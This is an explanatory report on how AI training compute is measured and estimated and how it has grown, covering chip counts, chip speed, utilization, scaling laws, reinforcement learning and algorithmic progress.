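# Growth in AI training compute from faster chips and large hardware purchases

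## What is training compute, and how do chips supply it?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model, and it is the usual measure of the size of a training effort. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that training compute for the leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. Developers achieved this growth by using faster chips, using many more of them, and training for longer.

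A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It does this over trillions of tokens. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, and running the model to answer requests or do tasks is called inference.

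Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding the results. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many of these operations in parallel, with fast memory stacked beside it to supply the data. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known examples. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million such chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

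One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP count measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures its speed. Many papers write "FLOPs" for either, so it is worth checking which one they mean. Chips usually multiply and add in one instruction, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's account of its methods, counts that as two FLOP because chip makers do. Some measuring software counts it as one, which halves the total.

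Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to represent each number, such as 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes numbers coarser but arithmetic faster, so a chip's speed depends on the precision. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia lists its H100, the flagship chip it released in 2022, at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A total in FLOP does not show which precision was used. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so its data count an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one.

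### The compute identity

Four numbers fix the total:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training**

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, has a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A single H100 at the same utilization would need nearly 25,000 years to do the same computation.

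A chip's peak speed comes from its datasheet, where it is easy to pick the wrong figure. Datasheets list speeds for different precisions, and some of these are "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip a share of the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training gets no benefit from this. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that Nvidia advertises 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of sparse 16-bit arithmetic for a cabinet of 72 GB200 chips, but the dense figure is half that, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Using the advertised figure would therefore double the estimate of training compute.

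Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. It is well below 100% because processors can multiply numbers faster than memory can deliver them, and because the chips in a cluster must exchange results over a network before continuing. According to Epoch AI, 30–50% is typical for large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38–43% when training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s.

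Utilization figures from 2026 vary more. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% on up to 512 older A100 chips. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports 21%, its best sustained figure, on 6,144 of Nvidia's much newer GB300s, so newer chips evidently don't guarantee high utilization. The mid-sized models in *Neurograf v1* (2026) ran at 48–52%, but on only four H100s, which spend little time waiting for the network.

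A run's elapsed time overstates the time spent on useful training, because large clusters often break down. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Reflection's run lasted 21.9 days, and only 77% of that time went into training steps that were kept in the final model. A typical restart took about an hour, much of it spent returning to full speed.

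### Doubling each factor

Doubling any one factor doubles the total. The example comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with either 200,000 chips, chips of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 80% utilization, or 180 days of training. In practice, making each of these changes involves very different work.

Doubling the number of chips takes money and electricity. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, from which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) calculates an average price of $25,000. At that price, another 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, not including servers, networking and buildings. Companies report spending on long-lived assets, such as data centers, servers and chips, as capital expenditure. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or nearly 1,400 with Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and for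 cooling, so the extra chips need about 140 megawatts.

Doubling the size of a cluster also slightly less than doubles the work it does. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, the speed of each chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, so the cluster's total speed rose by a factor of about 1.9. Meta had kept the amount of text per training step constant, which left each group of chips with less to do between exchanges of data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) simulated much bigger runs and found that, with most technology of the time, utilization would start to fall at around 10²⁸ FLOP, some 30 times the compute in the example.

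A developer can double peak speed by replacing its chips with a newer generation or by running its existing chips at lower precision. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed without new hardware, provided the model still trains properly. Some parts of the calculation usually have to stay at higher precision, so the actual speedup is smaller than the doubling on the datasheet.

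Utilization is the only factor with a fixed upper limit. A run at 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5 before reaching 100%, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes anything above 75% as very unlikely, even on a single chip. Raising utilization takes patient engineering. Reflection's staff found that one routine was tying up parts of the chip that the communication software needed, and replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%.

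Doubling the training time requires no new hardware. It uses the same 432 million chip-hours as doubling the chips, so a company that rents by the hour would pay about the same either way. But the model is finished three months later, and the cluster can't do anything else during those months. A rival who starts later can use better chips and methods, and may still finish first. Epoch AI has used trends in hardware, methods and budgets to estimate how long a run can get before it would be better to start later, and suggests that growth in training time could end around 2027.

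### Counting operations from the model

There is a way to reach the total without knowing anything about the chips:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The formula is often called 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) traces it to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Then the software works backward through the layers to determine how to change the parameters. For each layer, it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, which it needs to pass the error to the layer below. Each of these two computations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so together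 they add 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6 for each token.

Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A model's total inference compute therefore equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a range of open models and estimates that training Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters with 13 billion active, took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate for Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, is higher, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because all of its parameters are active and it trained on twice as many tokens.

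Reflection published enough about its Beam model to try both methods on it. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and its main training phase (pretraining) covered 23.8 trillion tokens. So 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. From the hardware side:

| Factor | Value for Beam's pretraining |
|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 GB300s |
| Peak speed, 16-bit dense | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
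| Utilization, restarts included | 18% |
| Time | 21.9 days, 77% of it productive |
| Product | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The results differ by about 8%, which is as close as can be expected from such rounded inputs. They agree partly because Reflection used the factor of 6 to calculate its utilization, but the agreement still confirms that the report's figures for chips, days and tokens are consistent with each other.

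The rule leaves out some computation, including attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The computation for attention grows with the length of the text. It was about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining. It was 22% for the dense model of roughly 8 billion parameters in *Format-Aware Fusion*, which processed sequences of 8,192 tokens and whose developers counted attention in full.

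A larger omission is the training done after pretraining. Beam then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. This stage used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-time of pretraining. Roughly four in five of those chips were running inference to generate the attempts. Inference leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so the stage's share of the FLOP must be smaller than its share of the chip-time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOP per parameter per generated token: 2 for the forward pass that generates the token, 2 for the forward pass of a reference model that checks it, and the usual 6 for learning. This calculation requires the number of generated tokens, which few developers publish.

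### Estimating what companies do not publish

Few developers of leading models publish as much as Reflection did. When Epoch AI knows how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on, it prefers to count operations, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess at chip utilization. Otherwise, it estimates compute from the type and number of chips and the length of the training run.

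When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is public, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would match the model's scores. This assumes that the developer's methods were about as efficient as everyone else's. Epoch AI says to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute affects scores, because they are derived from the scores themselves.

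Epoch AI labels each estimate "confident" (within a factor of 3 either way), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 31), with each range meant as a 90% confidence interval. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training duration. If the worked example's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ were speculative, its range would run from about 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. At fourfold growth a year, a factor of 31 is about two and a half years of growth. Such errors matter less for a trend across dozens of models than for a ranking of two.

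An outsider who knew only Beam's chips and its 21.9-day training time, and made the ordinary assumption of 40% utilization with no downtime, would estimate 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times too high. That is also the threshold above which the European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. PPC Land reports that developers may count either hardware use or operations, but the result must be accurate to within 30%.

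AI chips differ so much that a simple count is a poor measure of their total computing power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match that power. You et al. compare chips by peak speed at 8-bit precision, so 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100. The unit doesn't include memory, networking or utilization, so two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents may train a model at quite different speeds.

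For Nvidia, You and colleagues take the company's reported quarterly revenue, split it among chip types using remarks on earnings calls, and divide by estimated prices. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom and doesn't consistently separate AI from the rest of its capital expenditure, so they use Broadcom's revenue and estimate each TPU's cost from its parts list. For Amazon, they rely on the size of its data centers, which they determine partly from satellite images. They run each revenue model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and report a median with a 90% interval.

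Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The 15% shortfall on Blackwell is probably the better guide to the model's error, because the researchers had raised their price assumptions after an earlier version overshot Nvidia's figure for the H100's generation. Estimates for other companies may be less accurate, since Nvidia discloses the most. In January 2026, a single update raised the estimate of Google's computing power by 36% and its estimated number of chips by only 5%, because the researchers revised their assumptions about profit margins and about which TPUs Google bought when.

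## How much better does an AI model get with more compute?

More compute makes a language model better at predicting text, and the improvement is regular enough that developers can forecast it before they pay for a large training run. They do this with a formula called a scaling law, which predicts the model's loss. Loss measures prediction error on text the model did not see in training, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

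### Pretraining scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls as a power law in compute, parameters and training data, a result that textbooks such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teach. In a power law, each tenfold increase in the input divides the loss by the same factor. Kaplan's group recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers trained many large models on only about 300 billion tokens each.

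*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that this advice was wrong. After training more than 400 models, the DeepMind team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. It estimated that DeepMind's own Gopher model was four times too large for its compute and should have been trained on four times as many tokens. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher with about the same compute.

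*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out part of the model, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. By the paper's calculation, a developer who followed the old advice at 2023 budgets would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

Hoffmann's formula splits the loss into three parts:

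**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

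In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, fitted the formula again, and found that the published constants matched the points poorly. Margins of error as narrow as the paper's would have required over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably used fewer than 500. The new fit raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.28 to 0.37, and left α almost unchanged (0.34 to 0.35). Because α and β are now nearly equal, the formula supports increasing parameters and data at about the same rate, as Hoffmann's two other methods already did.

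Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer who grows both equally can multiply each by √10, or 3.16, with ten times the compute. The model penalty then shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.35, about 1.5, and the data penalty by about the same. Starting from Chinchilla, the two versions of the formula give:

| Part of the loss | Published fit, before → after | Corrected fit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
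| E | 1.690 → 1.690 | 1.817 → 1.817 |
| Model penalty, A/N^α | 0.083 → 0.056 | 0.081 → 0.055 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.163 → 0.118 | 0.075 → 0.049 |
| Total | 1.94 → 1.86 | 1.97 → 1.92 |

In the corrected version, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss that training can remove. Total loss falls by less than 3%, and the typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Another tenfold increase would remove a third of what is left, so it would take ten times as much compute as the previous increase and reduce the loss by about two-thirds as much.

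The figure of a third depends on the text and on how the software cuts it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues compare published exponents for loss against compute that range from about 0.09 to 0.15. At the low end, ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by only a fifth.

### Why a small change in loss can matter a lot

A 3% lower loss for ten times the money can still make a large difference, because many useful tasks take a long series of steps and one mistake can ruin the result. On a 50-step problem, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve the whole problem 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Someone who looked only at the final answers would see almost no change for a long time, and then a sudden jump.

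Benchmark scores show this pattern. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test but only 1% of the problems in a mock version of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4.5 solved 38% of the AIME problems two years later, and OpenAI's o3 solved 84% soon after that. By then GSM8K was too easy to distinguish good models from better ones, but o3 scored only 10% on FrontierMath, a much harder test.

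Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure progress across tests like these. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

**score = σ(α_b × [C_m − D_b])**

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b sets how steeply scores rise as capability nears the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks at once, which puts models on the same scale even if they have no tests in common. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

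### What ten times the compute does to measured capability

Comparing Meta's Llama models shows roughly how scores on the index change with compute. Within each generation, Meta trained the main sizes on about the same number of tokens, so compute grew in proportion to parameters. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data, and the last column scales each gain to a tenfold increase in compute.

| Comparison | Increase in compute | ECI | Points per tenfold |
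|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10× | 98 → 114 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 9× | 115 → 125 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 6× | 125 → 129 | 5 |

The gains get smaller as the models get bigger, but the last row is weak evidence of this. The 90% intervals for the two models overlap (120–127 and 125–131), and Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones after pretraining, which narrowed the gap. Adding parameters without adding data also isn't the best way to use more compute.

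The best score among frontier models rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024, and the best score among them has risen by about 14 points a year since. Training compute grows fourfold a year, which is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The Llama models gained 5 to 15 points per tenfold increase, so this growth would add 3 to 9 points a year. This is a crude estimate from models that are now small and old, but it suggests that pretraining compute alone cannot explain the recent pace.

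In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in early November. In its November 11 newsletter, it gave the new Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. The earlier trend predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, about 6 points above the trend, but up to half of that gap may come from the new method, which seems to have raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 3 points.

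### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between reasoning models and their predecessors, and it has its own scaling behavior. At first it used little compute compared with pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early-2025 reasoning model, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam took more chip-time than pretraining.

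Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether developers can predict its results. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters and math problems whose answers software can check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. A power law fitted the results less reliably than an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

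**pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling and C is the compute spent. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe. With that value, a run achieves 1% of the possible gain with a tenth of C_mid, half with C_mid, and 99% with ten times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute raises the pass rate very little unless something else changes.

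The team tested the formula on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours by fitting the curve to the first half, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Such forecasts let researchers compare recipes without running each one to the end. This helps because a recipe that leads early can have a lower ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast the model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself.

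The ceiling depends on the model and the set of training problems, so developers can raise it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final pass rate. Starting from a larger model helped most, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). When Khatri's team switched to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, the new model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. More pretraining compute can therefore make later reinforcement learning more productive.

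It is unclear whether these results hold for other kinds of problems or for much larger training runs. Nearly all the experiments used math, with some code, and the test problems closely resembled the training problems. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 7 million chip-hours, roughly 70 times as many as Khatri's longest run.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further after pretraining. GPT-5 still scores higher on the index, at 150 compared with 138 for GPT-4.5.

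### Separating compute from algorithmic progress

GPT-5 also illustrates algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute. Better training data counts as an improvement in method here, and it may matter more than better algorithms. Researchers often combine training compute and algorithmic progress as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can match one that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP the year before.

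Estimates of the annual gain from algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past language models and got about 3× a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4×, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anson Ho reviewed the later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and now guesses 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× to 60×.

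The highest figures, such as those in MIRI's analysis, measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. A developer can match an existing model with little compute by training a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. The usual calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, and distillation doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level of capability.

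Since compute and efficiency multiply, their shares of progress are shares of the logarithm. With training compute growing fourfold a year, the estimates imply very different answers:

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 1.57× | 75% |
| 3× | 56% |
| 10× | 38% |
| 60× | 25% |

The lowest rate comes from an experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models on combinations of public recipes and datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. This is well below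 44×, the product of the two separate gains, so they evidently overlap.

This supports Beren Millidge, who had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that cleaner and better-targeted data outweighed nearly all the changes to the models themselves. But small models may benefit more from careful filtering, since they have less room for useless material. And as Patel and Han point out, much research on model design served to keep very large runs from failing. An experiment with small models does not measure the benefit of that work, even though developers could not have used the extra compute without it.

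### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small LSTMs and Transformers. The LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, was standard before 2017. The Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

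They also removed several later improvements from a modern Transformer and found that these helped by about the same factor at every size they tested. They then extrapolated all the gains to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer
- 3.7× from Hoffmann's balance of parameters and data
- 2.6× from improvements that work equally well at any scale

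The product is about 3,400×, and the first two factors account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At the scale of the experiments, all known improvements together gave less than 100×. If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from running a few old ones on more chips, and a developer with little compute has gained far less from a decade of research than the headline estimates suggest.

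The extrapolation starts from models with at most 29 million parameters and covers about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in slope in their historical data and found them negligible. *The least understood driver* gives the experiment considerable weight but notes that the extrapolation is huge. It adds that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

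Another limit is that the switch to Transformers happened only once. A series of ever-larger Transformers seems to gain about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against an LSTM, but it gains nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Scale dependence can therefore explain high estimates that go back to 2012, but not why a 2025 Transformer needs less compute than a 2019 one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favored large scale but offers another explanation, that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at scale because companies were scaling up. If they had expected less compute, they might have found more methods that help small models.

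### A regression across 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a regression to relate models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to their training compute, release period and developer. The data covered 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (a 0.79 increase in log-odds), so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69%.

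Methods that spread across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, while the compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold. The researchers attribute most of the best model's performance to compute, with its share rising from 77% at the start to 88% at the end. Methods mattered far more for models below the frontier. The compute major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and models from the same company differed in efficiency by a factor of about 40.

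The 88% depends on GPT-4.5, for which the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 13 times the total in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, and it looks too high for a model released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 also appears unusually inefficient in the regression, as it would if the compute figure were inflated. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate and the slope stayed the same, compute would still explain about 2.1 of the 2.5 points of log-odds between the first and last leading models. The researchers also repeated the analysis without models that relied on this kind of estimate, and compute remained the main driver.

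The analysis excludes reasoning models for lack of data on the compute they use to answer questions. Its result therefore applies to a period when developers improved models mainly by pretraining larger ones, and it may overstate the role of training compute since then.

### Are returns diminishing?

Returns per FLOP clearly diminish, since the scaling law implies that each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. People disagree about whether each tenfold increase in compute still adds as much capability as the previous one did.

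Some evidence suggests that extra compute improves models less when they already use a lot of it. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into halves by compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. GPT-4.5 was a very large model for its time, yet it scored 2 points more on the capabilities index than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from the same month. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 5 points more than GPT-4.5.

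The regression result is less decisive than it looks, because errors in the compute figures flatten the estimated slope, and the figures for large proprietary models are the least certain. The index also shows no slowdown at the frontier. If compute grew at a constant rate and each tenfold increase brought the same gain, the index would rise steadily, and its rise has more than doubled in pace since 2024. But the index also reflects better data, better methods and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that the returns to compute alone have not fallen.

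Each additional point on the index may also represent a larger practical improvement than the last. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly doubled the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the nonprofit evaluator METR. If that relationship still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that models could complete tasks about seven times as long each year. However, benchmarks can overstate models' abilities because developers optimize for them. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that led the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

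The case for diminishing returns is strongest for pretraining alone. Developers have responded by moving compute into reinforcement learning. Khatri's results suggest that they will meet ceilings there too, and that starting from a larger pretrained model is one of the surest ways to raise those ceilings.

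## Has growth come more from better chips or from more of them?

Since 2018, the developers of the largest models have gained more training compute by adding chips than by switching to faster ones. About a third of the growth came from training for longer. In the wider chip market, however, faster chips supplied most of the growth between early 2024 and late 2025. Both findings come from splitting an overall growth rate into parts, and estimates of that rate have changed considerably.

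### Estimates of the overall trend

In 2018, OpenAI estimated in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or roughly 11× a year. In 2022, Epoch AI found much slower growth of about 4× a year since 2010 among notable models, a group that includes models with many citations, benchmark records, historical importance or many users. It repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates and got 4.1×.

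Many notable models are small, so Epoch AI also looked at the frontier, defined as models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2× a year (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×). Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers in the early 2010s used much less compute than they could have obtained, so they could expand quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters.

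The growth rate after 2018 depends heavily on whether the data include two programs that played the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games, and Epoch AI excludes them as untypical. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3× a year, because they raise the starting point. OpenAI's 2018 series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which helps explain why the series showed such fast growth.

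Fourfold annual growth has predicted the training compute of later models fairly well. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4× a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The same growth rate gives about 4 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that model used about 5 × 10²⁶.

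### Splitting the growth of the largest runs

Training compute is the product of chip count, speed per chip, utilization and time, so its yearly growth is the product of their yearly growth. Epoch AI estimated the growth of three of these factors for the ten largest models at any time since 2018. For each factor, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values:

**ln(value) = a + b × date**

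With dates in years, e^b is the yearly growth factor. A slope of 0.34, for example, means growth of 1.41× a year.

To see how much the results depended on the particular models in the data, the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew models at random from the dataset, with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then fitted the lines again, and repeated the whole process 500 times. The table gives the middle result and the range that contains 80% of the results. The last column is calculated from the middle results.

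| Factor | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.36× | 1.41× | 1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.50× | 1.69× | 1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.37× | 1.53× | 1.71× | 33% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 3.74× | 4.17× | 4.62× | |

Each share is again the factor's logarithm divided by the sum of the logarithms. The natural logarithms of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which add up to 1.29. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

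It seems clear that chip count has grown faster than chip speed, since even the low estimate for chip count (1.50× a year) is above the high estimate for speed (1.48×). Where training time ranks is less certain, because its range overlaps both of the others. Small differences in these rates become large over time. Over seven years, the median rates compound to 39 times as many chips, 11 times the speed per chip and 20 times the training time.

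The three medians multiply to only 3.65×, well short of 4.17×, mainly because some data are missing. A developer may name its chips but not say how long training took, or give the duration but not the chip count. Epoch AI therefore fitted each line to a different set of models, and growth rates from different sets need not multiply to the overall growth rate. When the researchers used only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and then fitted a line, they got 4.27×, which is not significantly different from 4.17×.

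The data are too limited to show that better utilization, the factor left out, explains the gap or contributed to growth at all. Only 22 models had utilization estimates, and among these it rose by about 1.1× a year, which would account for 7% of growth (90% interval 0% to 12%). The figure of 4.27× also leaves out utilization, and it is already slightly higher than the direct measurement.

Epoch AI also ran the analysis with the five or fifteen largest models instead of the ten largest. The results stayed about the same, although the share of growth from chip count rose from 40% to 48% for the top five. Starting the analysis in 2017 raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. If the other two rates stayed at their medians, chip count would still contribute the most, but only 37%, compared with 33% for chip speed.

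Developers cannot keep lengthening training at this rate, since runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. To keep compute growing as fast without longer runs, they would have to increase their clusters' total speed 4× a year. In these data, more and faster chips together increased it about 2.4× a year.

### What the largest machines show

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied AI supercomputers rather than AI models. They found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip had both grown by 1.6× a year, which would make the two factors equally important to growth.

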